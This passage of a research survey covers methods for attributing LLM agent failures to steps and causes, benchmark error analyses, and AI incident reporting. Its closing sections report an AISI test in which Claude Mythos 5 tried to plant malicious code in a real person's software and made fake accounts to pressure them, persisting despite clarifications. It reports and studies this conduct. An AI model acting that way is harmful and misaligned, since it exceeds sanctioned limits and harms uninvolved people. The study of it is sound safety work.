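But in some of these logs, a judge can find the injected error without understanding it. Guo, Long and Zhang (2026), in *BLADE*, noticed that the logs from one agent team also include a separate record of the orchestrator's instructions. In 636 of 811 runs, the injected error was the only entry that did not match this record, so they removed the record before testing their own method.

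Judges do better when they can investigate. *Verifying the Verifiers* describes a judge that sorts failed programming tasks by cause and can run code and tests as well as read the log. Its best version agreed with people almost as well as people agreed with each other (0.83 against 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement). Weaker judges tended to wrongly attribute the agent's failures to a defect in the task.

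### Why late steps attract the blame

An early mistake often looks harmless. In one Who&When log, a wrong click at step 12 takes the browser to an irrelevant page, and the agents spend the following steps trying to recover. Their failed attempts look worse than the click. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues call this downstream contamination. In the flight example, the false statement at step 5 is likewise more conspicuous than the wrong digit at step 2.

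The human labels may also mark too late a step. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had Claude reread 88 Who&When logs and find the earliest error that led to each failure. In 37 of them, that error came before the labelled step. The earliest error and the labelled step need not be the same, because correcting the earliest error might not have been enough to save the run.

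SOAP, Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues' method, tries to pass the blame back. It runs an open-weight language model over the log and records the model's internal activations at each step. It compares these with activations from a collection of other failed runs, in which most steps are ordinary, and gives a step a high score *S* if it fits the usual patterns poorly. It then adds evidence from later steps:

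$$\tilde S_i = S_i + \gamma B_i$$

*B*ᵢ is the average score of the steps after step *i*, weighted by how much attention the model pays to step *i* when it processes each of them. The constant γ sets how much this evidence counts.

Suppose the five steps of the flight booking have scores of 1, 4, 2, 2 and 5, so the final message looks worst. If the weighted average of the scores after step 2 is 3 and γ is 0.6, the score of step 2 rises to 4 + 0.6 × 3 = 5.8. The last step has no later steps, so its score stays at 5, and SOAP now identifies the misread price at step 2 as the cause. However, the score of the correct click at step 4 also rises, from 2 to 5, because only one step follows it and the weighted average of a single score is that score, however weakly the model attends to the click.

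On the short logs, this correction raised step accuracy from 39.2% to 47.6%. On the long logs, where contamination should matter most, accuracy rose only from 33.3% to 34.5%. The test set has 29 long logs, so the gain amounts to about one more correct log in total across three trials. The collection of failed runs needs no step labels, but Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues used labelled logs to choose γ and other settings.

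ReCast also starts from a model's activations, but it learns from labelled examples. Jin and colleagues trained a small network on 1,496 failed and 1,044 successful runs. The network receives the activations for every step and how far they differ from the average in successful runs. It processes the whole log at once, so its score for an early step can depend on later ones. In training, it learns to rank the step labelled as the error above all others, including the more conspicuous steps that follow. Training also uses two steps from before the error, the latest one and the one the network scores highest, which should keep it from choosing steps that are too early.

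BLADE checks more specifically whether each step used its sources correctly. In one log, a program correctly reports that Braintree and Honolulu are the presidential birthplaces farthest apart. The next agent misreads the result as Honolulu and Quincy, and later steps repeat the mistake. BLADE has labels for misinterpreting a correct source and for passing on an error from an earlier step. In the flight example, it should mark step 2 as a misinterpretation and step 3 as an inherited error.

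| Method | Tested by | Short logs (%) | Long logs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | Jin and colleagues | 16 | 6 |
| ReCast | Jin and colleagues | 45 | 33 |
| SOAP | Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues | 48 | 34 |
| BLADE | Guo and colleagues | 54 | 31 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, asked directly | Zheng and colleagues | 52 | 36 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, asked directly | Zheng and colleagues | 46 | 39 |

The researchers used different selections of logs, so differences of a few points between their results mean little. The specialised methods are not clearly better than simply asking a large model, although SOAP gets its result with a much smaller model. Results also depend on the prompt and the model. When Jin and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Luna the whole log and asked which step caused the failure, it identified the correct step in 27% of short logs and 18% of long ones.

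### Rerunning the rest of the run

All of these methods infer a cause from a record of a single run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that a label assigned by reading a finished log cannot distinguish a cause of the failure from something that merely occurred alongside it. Replay methods change one step and rerun the agent from there.

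Shah's Causal Agent Replay keeps everything before a chosen step, has the same model take that step again, and continues to the end. It repeats this many times, because a language model may act differently each time, and measures how much the failure rate changes. Rerunning from an earlier step that went fine can change the rate as much as rerunning from the faulty one. Suppose the booking agent opens the list correctly at step 1, misreads the price at step 2 in 30% of attempts, and never errs otherwise. Rerunning from step 2 lowers the failure rate from 100% to 30%. Rerunning from step 1 does the same, because it repeats step 2. Rerunning from step 3 or later keeps the misread price in the agent's notes, so every rerun fails. Shah therefore attributes the failure to the latest step at which a rerun still makes a statistically clear difference, which here is step 2.

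The answer can depend on the number of reruns, though. Suppose the agent rechecks the page at step 3 in a fifth of reruns and corrects the price. With two corrections in ten reruns, a 95% bootstrap interval for the effect still includes zero, so the method attributes the failure to step 2. With ten corrections in 50 reruns, the interval excludes zero, and the method attributes the failure to step 3, even though the agent's choice there was reasonable and the step only offered a last chance to notice the error.

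Shah also uses Shapley values for failures that occur only when two bad steps combine. In a synthetic example with a known answer, the two responsible steps had values of 0.44 and 0.45, and a harmless third step had a value near zero. The method has not yet had a comparable test on real agent failures.

*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) uses corrected steps instead of fresh attempts. A language model proposes three small corrections to a step, and the step counts as responsible if any of them turns the failure into a success. In the flight example, the agent would succeed if a correction fixed the price at step 2, chose flight 517 at step 3, or clicked that flight's button at step 4. CausalFlow could therefore count the original click as responsible along with the misread price, even though the click itself was correct. It would not count step 5, because a more honest message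 would not change the booking. As with CanTest, a successful correction does not prove that the corrected step was at fault.

Bonagiri and colleagues report repairs for 555 of 1,299 failed runs. But they reran the later steps only on programming tasks, which account for 201 of the repairs. For the other 354, a model predicted whether the correction would have worked.

Replay also has to restore the agent's surroundings exactly. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools failed at random. With a tool failure rate of 20%, the restored copies differed from the original run in 20 of the 24 states, because the saved states left out the position of the random number generator. Once they restored that too, all 24 matched. Copies restored from the same saved state had always agreed with each other, so comparing only the copies would not have revealed the problem.

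Real bookings are even harder to replay, since 50 reruns could buy 50 tickets. Shah's demonstrations use simulated tools for this reason. Where replay is possible, it may improve diagnosis only slightly. On TraceElephant, letting a judge rerun the suspected steps raised step accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3%.

### What a log has to contain

Finding the step where an agent went wrong does not explain why it failed. On Who&When Pro, DeFA identifies the right step in 80.3% of logs but the right kind of error in only 41.0%. Even the right kind of error may not show whether the agent lacked information, chose badly or failed to carry out its choice, because categories such as "hallucination" do not distinguish between these causes.

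Wang and colleagues come closer with a scheme that separates misread observations from wrong decisions made with adequate information, and both from faults in tools. They added a decision tree for assigning these labels because annotators otherwise disagreed. Most errors began as wrong decisions or as facts the agent had made up. In 72% of the 95 failed runs they studied, the log contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. But a log may not show whether the agent misread that evidence or ignored it. Claude labelled the logs, reading each one once, and rated its confidence as high for only 38 runs.

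Some of the uncertainty comes from incomplete logs. Who&When records what each agent wrote but not everything it received. Chen and colleagues estimate that this makes at least 21% of its failures impossible to attribute reliably. TraceElephant also records each agent's input, the raw tool results and the system's configuration. Removing the inputs and configuration lowered one judge's accuracy at identifying the faulty step from 30% to 17%, and its accuracy at identifying the responsible agent from 66% to 54%.

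To separate perception from action, a log needs still more. The columns below give four explanations for the same wrong booking:

| What the log could record | Outdated page | Misread price | Bad choice | Misplaced click |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True price of flight 517 | $130 | $130 | $130 | $130 |
| Price on the page the agent received | $230 | $130 | $130 | $130 |
| Price the agent states | $230 | $230 | $130 | $130 |
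| Flight the agent intends to book | 602 | 602 | 602 | 517 |
| Button clicked | 602 | 602 | 602 | 602 |
| Flight booked | 602 | 602 | 602 | 602 |

A log with only the last two rows would be identical in all four cases, just as the cart's log is identical under a push and a drift. When the log has all six rows, the fault lies between the first two adjacent rows that are inconsistent. If the agent had clicked the button for flight 517 but the server had booked flight 602, the mismatch would be between the last two rows, and the fault would be in actuation after the click.

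The true price is the hardest entry to obtain outside a simulator because it needs an independent source. The agent's stated belief is easy to record but may be incomplete. Zheng and colleagues found that language models can contain information that they do not express. A 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen named the step that caused the failure in at most 14% of short Who&When logs, while a simple classifier applied to its activations identified it in 48%. An agent's note about a price could likewise omit something that influenced its choice.

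Asking for more detailed records can also lower the agent's performance. CausalFlow requires the agent to label each step and list what that step depends on. An agent working this way solved 75.0% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 88.1% when it could reason freely.

The log should also cover the software around the agent. Wang and colleagues found that 26 of the 58 long Who&When runs ended when a model provider's content filter stopped the orchestrator. The surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written. In 21 of these runs, the agent label names an agent other than the orchestrator as the cause. Neither the agent label nor the step label can represent the crash.

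Some failures remain ambiguous even with a good log. *CARE* (2026) describes a system for improving customer-service agents. Where it can, the system combines logs with replay, varying the model, its instructions and its tools independently. If that does not isolate the cause, the system records several causes or "unknown", so that it does not train the model to work around a broken tool.

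## What current agent benchmarks measure and what they mix together

Developers mostly compare agents by benchmark scores, which usually do not show why a run failed. Several research groups have therefore sorted benchmark failures by cause, but their results seem to conflict on how often agents misread what they see.

### Six benchmarks

The table covers five benchmarks for software agents and one for robots. OSWorld contains tasks in ordinary desktop programs, and WebArena contains tasks on working copies of websites. The Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) tests whether a model calls the right functions with the right arguments. In SWE-bench, the agent must fix a reported problem in a real software project. τ-bench is the customer-service benchmark with the simulated airline, and LIBERO is the set of simulated robot-arm tasks.

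| Benchmark (recent version) | What the agent sees | How it acts | Can a perfect version replace either side? | Does the official score separate them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld (OSWorld-Verified, OSWorld-v2) | Screenshots, optionally a text list of screen elements | Clicks, typing, commands | Largely, with a text list for the picture and exact positions for clicks | No |
| WebArena (with corrected answers) | Web pages as text or screenshots | Clicks and typing | Largely, since numbered page elements prevent misplaced clicks | No |
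| τ-bench (τ²-bench) | Customer messages, tool results | Messages, tool calls | Tools are already accurate by design | No |
| BFCL (version 4) | Requests, function descriptions, earlier results | Function calls | Mostly built in, since many tasks check the call without running it | Only by type of task |
| SWE-bench (Verified) | Problem report, source code, program output | Edits, commands | Partly, by naming the files to change | No |
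| LIBERO | Camera images, the arm's position, an instruction | Arm movements | Yes, because the simulator knows where everything is | No |

In each of the six benchmarks, an experimenter could replace at least one side, perception or action, but no official score uses such a replacement. SWE-bench separately reports results for one, in which models are given the files that the correct fix changes. BFCL gives separate scores for categories such as single calls and longer conversations. A low score in one category shows which tasks a model finds hard, but not whether it misread the request or chose the wrong function.

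τ-bench and BFCL mostly give the agent reliable tools, so a high score on either is weak evidence about how the agent would cope with stale data or lost updates.

Comparing scores on two narrow benchmarks can be more informative than one overall score. ScreenSpot-Pro tests only grounding: given a screenshot of professional software and a description of a target, the model must return a point inside that target. The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) lists a score of 72.9% on ScreenSpot-Pro but only 6.1% on τ²-bench for GUI-Owl-1.5-32B, a model specialised in operating screens. Qwen3.5-27B, a general model, scored 68.4% on ScreenSpot-Pro and 89.2% on τ²-bench. The specialised model is good at finding buttons, so its low τ²-bench score must have another cause, perhaps trouble following the benchmark's airline rules or writing valid tool calls.

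### One benchmark, two ways to act

Agents tested on the same benchmark can perceive and act in different ways. Qwen-UI-Agent, for example, can type commands to the operating system as well as click. On OSWorld-Verified, commands made up 40.7% of its actions, and it used at least one in 92.0% of tasks. Editing a spreadsheet file with a command avoids the risk of clicking in the wrong place. An agent's OSWorld score may therefore improve because it clicks less, even if its clicks are no more accurate.

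Commands also change what the agent perceives. In one task, an earlier version of the model worked only from text extracted from a receipt, mistook a "Cash Out" for income, and reported success without checking. After further training, the model opened the receipt as an image and correctly recorded the amount as an expense.

The version of the benchmark matters even more. Qwen-UI-Agent completed 79.5% of the tasks on OSWorld-Verified but 13.9% on the harder OSWorld-v2, where it scored 40.0% with partial credit. Partial credit measures how much of a task the agent completed, but not why it failed to finish.

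### Three error analyses

Choi, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough*, sorted the failures of GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, which worked from screenshots. A language model read each run and assigned every label that applied. On 316 OSWorld tasks, the results were:

| Label | What it covers | Share of tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive failure | Misunderstanding the goal, the next step or the progress so far | 82.6 |
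| Misread screen | A wrong belief about what the screen shows | 73.1 |
| Hidden operation | Not finding an action behind a menu or keyboard shortcut | 67.1 |
| Misplaced click | Naming the right target but missing it | 27.5 |

These are shares of all tasks, including those the model completed. GPT-5.4-mini scored only 18.3%, so the cognitive label must apply to nearly every failed run. The four figures add up to 250%, or about three labels per failed run. The figures show how often each problem occurred, but not how many failures fixing it would prevent.

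The labels can overlap in a single run. One agent had to play a video stream in a media player. It opened the right dialog, missed the Play button, and assumed the task was complete. Missing the button counts as a misplaced click, and assuming success counts as a cognitive failure, since that label includes believing a failed action succeeded. If the player visibly showed no video, the agent may also have misread the screen.

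On 50 tasks from the web benchmark WebForge, misplaced clicks affected 70.0% and hidden operations 8.0%. Choi and colleagues attribute this to web pages having many small targets but showing most of their controls openly. On AgentNetBench, where the model predicts a single action from a recorded screenshot, the most common problem was misreading the screen, which affected 45.1% of actions.

Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) found almost no misreading in the failed runs they checked for *AppSim-Bench*, a benchmark of 557 tasks in 17 simulated phone apps. The best of 19 agents completed 50.3% of the tasks, and all 19 failed the same 28.6%. The researchers checked by hand whether three models had read the numbers correctly in 27 shopping-app tasks that involved counting, adding or comparing numbers. They found one reading error in the 1,287 steps of 62 failed runs, and concluded that almost all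 the failures came from reasoning.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, November 2026) is a set of 544 questions that people find easy. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the models' wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with visual questions than with text questions.

### Why these results are compatible

The three studies counted different things:

| Study | Unit | What counts as a perception failure | Result |
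|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues, OSWorld | All tasks | Wrong belief about the screen | 73.1% |
| Choi and colleagues, AgentNetBench | All single actions | Wrong belief about the screen | 45.1% |
| Feng and colleagues | Steps in failed runs | Number read or extracted wrongly | 0.08% |
| Kelly and colleagues | Wrong answers | Error of visual perception | 73% |

The two 73% figures match only by coincidence. On OSWorld, 73% is the share of all tasks in which the agent misread something, whether or not that caused the failure. In *Humanity's First Exam*, it is the share of wrong answers attributed to vision. The five best of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the exam's questions correctly on a single try. If the 73% also holds for them, visual errors affected only about 1.5% to 3% of all their answers. The exam's questions were also built from ones that some model had already got wrong,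 so they overrepresent whatever models find hard.

Reporting errors per step instead of per run can make a problem look much smaller. The failed runs in the shopping app averaged 21 steps. If an agent misread the screen in 6% of steps, and the errors were independent, about 73% of runs of that length would contain at least one misreading. But per-step counting does not explain the low figure from AppSim-Bench, because one error in 62 runs is only 1.6% even when counted per run.

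The definition of misreading probably matters more. Feng and colleagues compared the numbers the agent used with those on the screen. Choi and colleagues' label includes wrong beliefs about whether a dialog is open, which object is selected or how a list is sorted. An agent could read every price correctly and still be wrong about whether it had sorted the products by price.

Feng and colleagues also treat stopping before the end of a list as a separate problem. One task that every agent failed required adding up the three most expensive items in a long shopping cart. The right total was 3,118.98, but every total the agents gave was lower, such as 2,868.98 or 1,698.98, as would happen if they had not scrolled to the end. This counts here as a decision error because the agents could have kept scrolling, but other researchers might call it a perception failure.

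The agents also differed in ability and in the help they received. The shopping app audit used Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and its test software labeled the elements on the screen so the models could refer to them. GPT-5.4-mini worked without such labels. Feng and colleagues caution that weaker agents may misread more often, and that the findings from one app may not apply to others.

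So none of these results gives a general rate of perception failure. Strong models seem to read clearly displayed numbers reliably, while a small model working from raw screenshots often misidentified the state of a desktop program.

### Is a misplaced click a failure of perception or action?

A misplaced click looks like an action failure because the agent chose the right target and missed it. Choi and colleagues use the label only when the agent's written reasoning names the right target. If the reasoning names the wrong target, they classify the failure as cognitive or as a misread screen.

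Under this rule, better decisions can make clicking look worse. When Choi and colleagues gave GPT-5.4-mini full screenshots from earlier runs as memory, cognitive failures fell from 82.6% to 75.0%, but misplaced clicks rose from 27.5% to 36.1%. They attribute the increase to irrelevant detail in the extra screenshots. Another possible reason is that a click counts as misplaced only when the agent has chosen the right target, so an agent that chooses well more often has more chances to misclick.

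This second effect can't be the full explanation, because a memory of small, relevant image crops reduced all four problems. Misread screens fell the most, from 73.1% to 32.3%, yet the success rate rose only from 18.3% to 27.2%. Most of the runs that no longer had a misread screen presumably failed for another reason.

*NaturalGAIA* (Zheng, Cui and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of long tasks across several apps, also counts imprecise clicks as action failures. It defines an operational error as correct perception followed by an imprecise action, and a perceptual error as a failure to extract information from the screen. Operational errors were the most common kind, at 19% to 30%. But the paper explains them partly as a visual problem, since models tend to give wrong coordinates on crowded screens. Delay also causes them. If a pop-up appears while the model is still choosing an action, the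 click may land exactly where the model intended but on a changed screen, so the underlying problem is perception.

Zheng and colleagues also compared two programs for carrying out the steps. One used only screenshots and coordinates. The other also received the phone's list of screen elements and could tap an element by its identifier, which rules out wrong coordinates. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, operational errors fell only from 25.6% to 20.0%, while perceptual errors fell from 7.1% to 3.3%. The programs differed in other ways too, but if wrong coordinates had caused most of the operational errors, those errors would probably have fallen further.

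Results from ScreenSpot-Pro also suggest that many misplaced clicks have a visual cause. When models could zoom in on part of the screenshot, the score of ByteDance's Seed 2.1 Pro rose from 65.3% to 80.7%, and that of Qwen-UI-Agent from 76.6% to 81.5%, probably in part because the models could see some targets more clearly. Zooming in does not test perception alone, though, because the same coordinate error in a zoomed image is also a smaller distance on the full screen.

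A misplaced click therefore needs a further test before anyone classes it as a perception failure or an action failure. The evaluator could have the same model choose from a numbered list of elements instead of giving coordinates, as in the perfect-grounding tests. If the model then picks the right element, it had identified the target but failed to locate it precisely. If it still picks the wrong one, the problem arose before the model had to locate the target.

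### Other labels that do not match

The MAI-UI team reviewed every failed run of another Alibaba model, Qwen 3.7 Plus, on two sets of tasks on physical phones. They assigned 40.3% of the failures to "execution capability limitations" and 52.0% to "real-world scenario challenges":

| Group | Failure | Share of failures (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | Not finding a function deep inside an app | 19.5 |
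| Execution | Repeating actions that do not work | 14.3 |
| Execution | Forgetting which subtasks are finished | 6.5 |
| Real-world challenges | Misreading the page | 24.7 |
| Real-world challenges | Pop-ups, paywalls, CAPTCHAs and blank pages | 18.2 |
| Real-world challenges | Trouble with sliders, scroll wheels and date pickers | 9.1 |
| Other | Stopping too early, for example | 7.7 |

None of the three kinds of failure that this scheme labels "execution" involves a blocked or misplaced action, and most look like decision errors. The second group combines misread pages with trouble moving a slider, so the split between 40.3% and 52.0% doesn't compare perception with action. The individual rows are more useful, but they may be based on few failures. The percentages are consistent with a total of 77 failures. If that is the total, only seven involved sliders and similar controls.

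Applying the definitions from the three schemes to the same failures shows how far they differ:

| Failure | Choi and colleagues | Zheng and colleagues | Qwen-UI-Agent report | Terms used here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent never opens the menu that contains the right command | Hidden operation | Lack of knowledge | Execution | Decision error, if it had reason to look there |
| The agent takes grey example text in a search box for text already entered | Misread screen | Perceptual error | Real-world challenge | Degraded perception |
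| A pop-up appears after the screenshot and the click hits it | No clear label | Operational error | Real-world challenge | Degraded perception, because the screenshot is out of date |

The meaning of "grounding" varies too. One of the MAI-UI team's own test sets, confusable-element grounding, requires the model to pick the right target among elements that look alike or have similar meanings. An agent that deliberately clicks the wrong one of two similar buttons would fail this test, but Choi and colleagues would not call the mistake a grounding error. Readers therefore need to check the definitions before comparing error rates from two papers, even if the labels are the same.

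### Runs that go wrong and recover

A final score also leaves out mistakes that the agent corrects. In *How GUI Agents Fail*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) introduce GraceBench, which has 169 tasks in ten real Android apps. They mapped each app's screens and the actions that lead from one to another, and they use these maps to label every step of a run as on the path, without effect, a deviation or a recovery. They tested 11 models on two versions of each task, for 3,718 runs in total.

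Of the 1,294 successful runs, 51% contained a deviation or a loop of repeated actions. A deviation may do no lasting harm if the agent only opens the wrong page, but in a booking app the agent could reserve the wrong flight and then cancel it.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest success rate, at 63.9%, but the lowest recovery score. This score counts a deviation as 1/*n* if the agent gets back on the path after *n* steps, and as zero if it never does. With detailed instructions, GPT-5.6 Sol got back on the path after 56% of its deviations. GUI-Owl-1.5-8B, which completed only 17% of the tasks, got back on the path after 82% of its deviations.

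Each model had to recover from its own mistakes, so these figures do not prove that GPT-5.6 Sol is worse at recovering. A strong model may make only mistakes that are hard to notice or undo.

*Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (Bu, Liu et al., 2026) avoids this problem by giving every agent the same mistakes. Its benchmark, GUI-RobustEval, replays a run up to an error that another agent made, then hands control to the agent being tested either immediately or up to five steps later. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-Plus completed 55.1% of the tasks when it took over immediately and 33.5% when it took over five steps later. Across five strong agents, bad plans and wrong beliefs about progress were much harder to recover from than low-level execution errors.

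Even this test mixes noticing a mistake with being able to correct it. GPT-5.1 completed 23.4% of the tasks when it took over immediately and worked alone, but 55.8% when paired with Jedi-7B, a model specialised in grounding. It showed awareness of the error about equally often in both cases (33.9% and 34.6% across all takeover points). The improvement therefore seems to come mainly from more accurate clicks, but a ranking would show only the recovery rates.

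GraceBench also includes a rough test of planning. One version of each task states only the goal, while the other describes a working route step by step. Averaged over the 11 models, the detailed version reduced deviations from 28% to 23% of steps, but success was about the same (34%, compared with 35% for the goal-only version). Not knowing the route was apparently not the main obstacle for most models, though following one prescribed route may have created new problems that cancelled out the benefit. With the detailed version, success rose from 41% to 51% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash but fell from 24% to 17% for GUI-Owl-1.5-8B.

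GraceBench's step labels usually do not show what caused a problem. For example, a click that has no effect may have missed its target, hit something that isn't a button, or reached an app that had stopped responding.

### When the test itself is faulty

A run can also fail because of an error in the benchmark. While testing Qwen-UI-Agent on WebArena, the MAI-UI team found several wrong reference answers and errors in the official scoring scripts. A wrong reference answer can make a correct run count as a failure, and the score doesn't show the mistake. The team corrected the answers and scripts before reporting a score of 73.6%. The Kimi K2.5 team also used a corrected version of the benchmark.

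These corrections make comparisons with older results harder. The MAI-UI team retested several competing models under the same conditions but took other scores from earlier publications. The human score of 78.2% also comes from the original WebArena paper, so the 4.6-point gap between people and Qwen-UI-Agent may partly reflect different answer keys. Similar problems led to OSWorld-Verified and SWE-bench Verified, after reviewers found tasks with unclear instructions or faulty checks in the original versions.

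On live services, the environment can also fail during a run. Interruptions such as CAPTCHAs and blank pages caused 18.2% of Qwen 3.7 Plus's failures. The MAI-UI team attributes these failures to a weakness of the model, its lack of experience in recovering from interruptions. That is fair if the agent can reach the goal another way, but if the only route is blocked, a better model would fail too.

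Zhang and colleagues reran 78 GraceBench runs that had ended in an error and ten that had not started properly. These made up 2.4% of all runs. Counting them as failures would have barely changed the overall average, but could have changed the ranking if most of them had involved the same model.

Simulated apps avoid changing content and network problems, but people have to build them correctly. For AppSim-Bench, Feng and colleagues found that no page of a simulated food-delivery app passed its first review, and pages needed an average of 2.3 rounds of corrections. Reviewers then completed some tasks correctly and failed others on purpose to check that the scoring program could tell the difference. They found no wrong verdicts. This kind of fault injection tests the benchmark rather than the agent, and it can catch a faulty check before any model is tested.

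A faulty or simplified environment can also make an agent look better than it is. In AppSim-Bench, pages that no task requires show only a notice that they are under development. An agent can tell from the notice that it has taken a wrong turn, whereas in the real app it might have wandered further. In 28 of 654 audited runs (4.3%), the agent reached such a page and still succeeded. In some of those runs it would have found its way back anyway, so the notices added at most 4.3 points to the success rate.

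## What AI incident databases record about cause

Benchmarks cover only the failures that someone has built a test for. Failures in ordinary use become public mainly through news stories and company statements, and several organisations now collect these reports in a common format, much as California did with disengagements. For many AI incidents the evidence is a news article, which limits how precisely anyone can record the cause.

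### Causes inferred from news reports

The AI Incident Database is a public collection that many people and organisations maintain together. The AI Incident Database's *GMF* page describes one of its classification schemes, named for goals, methods and failures. For each incident, an annotator records what the system was for, what technology it used and what technical failure led to the harm. News reports often lack technical detail, so the annotator marks each label as known (almost certainly correct) or potential (probably correct) and attaches the passage that supports it. The most common labels for technical failures are:

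| Known failure | Incidents | Potential failure | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalization failure | 68 | Limited dataset | 26 |
| Unsafe exposure or access | 47 | Distributional bias | 25 |
| Lack of transparency | 42 | Generalization failure | 24 |
| Distributional bias | 39 | Incomplete data attribute capture | 20 |
| Misinformation generation hazard | 36 | Underfitting | 15 |

These labels do not identify which step of the perception and action loop was affected. A generalization failure, for example, means that a model does badly on cases unlike its training data. A self-driving car with this problem might miss a pedestrian, which is degraded perception, or see her and choose a bad manoeuvre, which is a decision error.

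The label "Incomplete data attribute capture" sounds closest to missing information. It is among the five most common potential failures but not the five most common known ones, perhaps because journalists rarely find out what data a system received. None of the common labels describes a blocked or altered action.

Most incidents probably have no known technical failure on record. The database's incident numbering has passed 1,600, and the five most common labels for known failures cover at most 232 incidents, or about 14%. Rarer labels would add some more.

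The database's other schemes record less about cause. One from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, separates tangible from intangible harms, and harms that have occurred from those that may occur later. According to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), 214 incidents then had CSET classifications. Another sorts incidents by type of risk. An earlier count on the AI Incident Database's *MIT* page puts 270 incidents under "AI system safety, failures, and limitations", a category that could include a misread sensor, a jammed gripper and a bad plan.

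Suppose a newspaper reported that an AI agent had put a customer on the wrong flight. An annotator could not tell whether the cause was a stale timetable, a bad choice or a lost update unless the reporter had found out. The annotator could explain the cause in the scheme's free-comment field, but the information would have to come from someone with access to the logs.

### Reports to governments

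Official reporting systems can require information from the companies involved. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, identify seven aspects of the design of such systems, including the policy goal and who submits the reports. Both affect what a report can reveal about cause.

The OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* proposes 29 reporting criteria. These should help policymakers understand incidents in different contexts, identify high-risk systems, and assess risks and effects on people and the planet. Policymakers could do most of this without knowing whether a system had received bad information or failed to carry out an action. For example, a report could show that a medical system harmed patients, and how badly, before anyone had diagnosed the fault.

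In the European Union, the party that files the report is better placed to know the cause. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to notify national market surveillance authorities of serious incidents, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025). The Commission issued a draft template in September 2025. It has five sections, beginning with administrative information and data about the system, according to OlarteMoure's *How to report serious AI incidents*. A provider that has the logs could state in its account of the incident whether the cause was a false reading or a blocked command.

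A provider may define the system as only its own product and report a stale timetable as an external fault. Providers may also hesitate to blame their own product. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, but that note concerns a separate template for general-purpose models with systemic risk, which the draft for high-risk systems does not cover.

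The threshold for a serious incident also excludes most of the failures discussed so far. The incident must involve death, serious damage to health, property or the environment, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a violation of fundamental rights. A wrong flight booking would rarely qualify, so even reports that recorded every cause accurately would omit most everyday failures of software agents.

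### Telling the model that its target was real

Two companies and a government body published unusually detailed accounts of AI incidents in 2026, and one includes an experiment on cause. In July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, was testing whether AI agents with internet access and the usual cyber safeguards turned off could retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In the most severe case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real person's software project and created fake accounts to pressure that person into accepting it. No real-world harm resulted, according to AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026).

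Even the number of incidents depends on whether a source counts actions, runs or whole episodes. AISI's technical paper, which the software developer Simon Willison quotes, counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 attempts by all the agents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs. The AI Incident Database's *Supply chains* page lists the whole episode as one incident and attributes 17 of the 19 actions to Mythos 5. The 17 actions are compatible with the nine runs because one run can include several actions.

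In its reasoning, Mythos 5 described the person it was targeting as simulated. This suggests a perception failure, in which the model attacked because it did not know the person was real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by giving the model that information.

On long tasks, a model periodically replaces its history with a summary. Järviniemi and colleagues took the summary from just before the attack and removed wording that falsely described real people as simulated. They then added up to 16 clarifications, for instance that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The model continued from the edited summary for up to 50 turns, using simulated tools that could not reach the internet. The researchers ran 25 trials at each of nine levels of clarification, from none to all 16. They also gave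 the model the same summaries and asked it directly about the target.

With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the scope of the test. But its behaviour did not change. Even with all 16 clarifications, it went on to prepare, attempt or complete an attack in all 25 trials.

This counts against missing information as the cause, because supplying it should then have reduced the attacks. The model's answers to direct questions also show that it could draw the right conclusion from the summary. When the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in only 3 of 25 trials, so it was not simply ignoring the summary while it worked. AISI still found those three trials concerning. The model responded to an instruction in the summary but not to facts about its target in the same text, so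 if it accepted those facts, the attack was a decision error.

The experiment could have missed a small effect. With 25 attacks in 25 trials, the true rate of stopping could still be about 10%. The model also attacked about as often without any clarifications, so the added facts might have made it less inclined to attack without changing the outcome.

### Did the model believe it?

A model can read a statement without accepting it, and its answer to a direct question may not reflect the belief it acts on. In the trials with all 16 clarifications, Järviniemi and colleagues also asked Mythos 5 about the target after every turn. The longer it had worked on the task, the more often it answered that the person was simulated, although the evidence did not support this. It may have accepted the clarifications at first and later discounted them.

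The written reasoning doesn't settle the question either. Among the models that continued the attack, the share of attacking runs that contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems ranged from 11% to 57%, depending on the model. In the other runs, the record doesn't show whether the model thought about the target.

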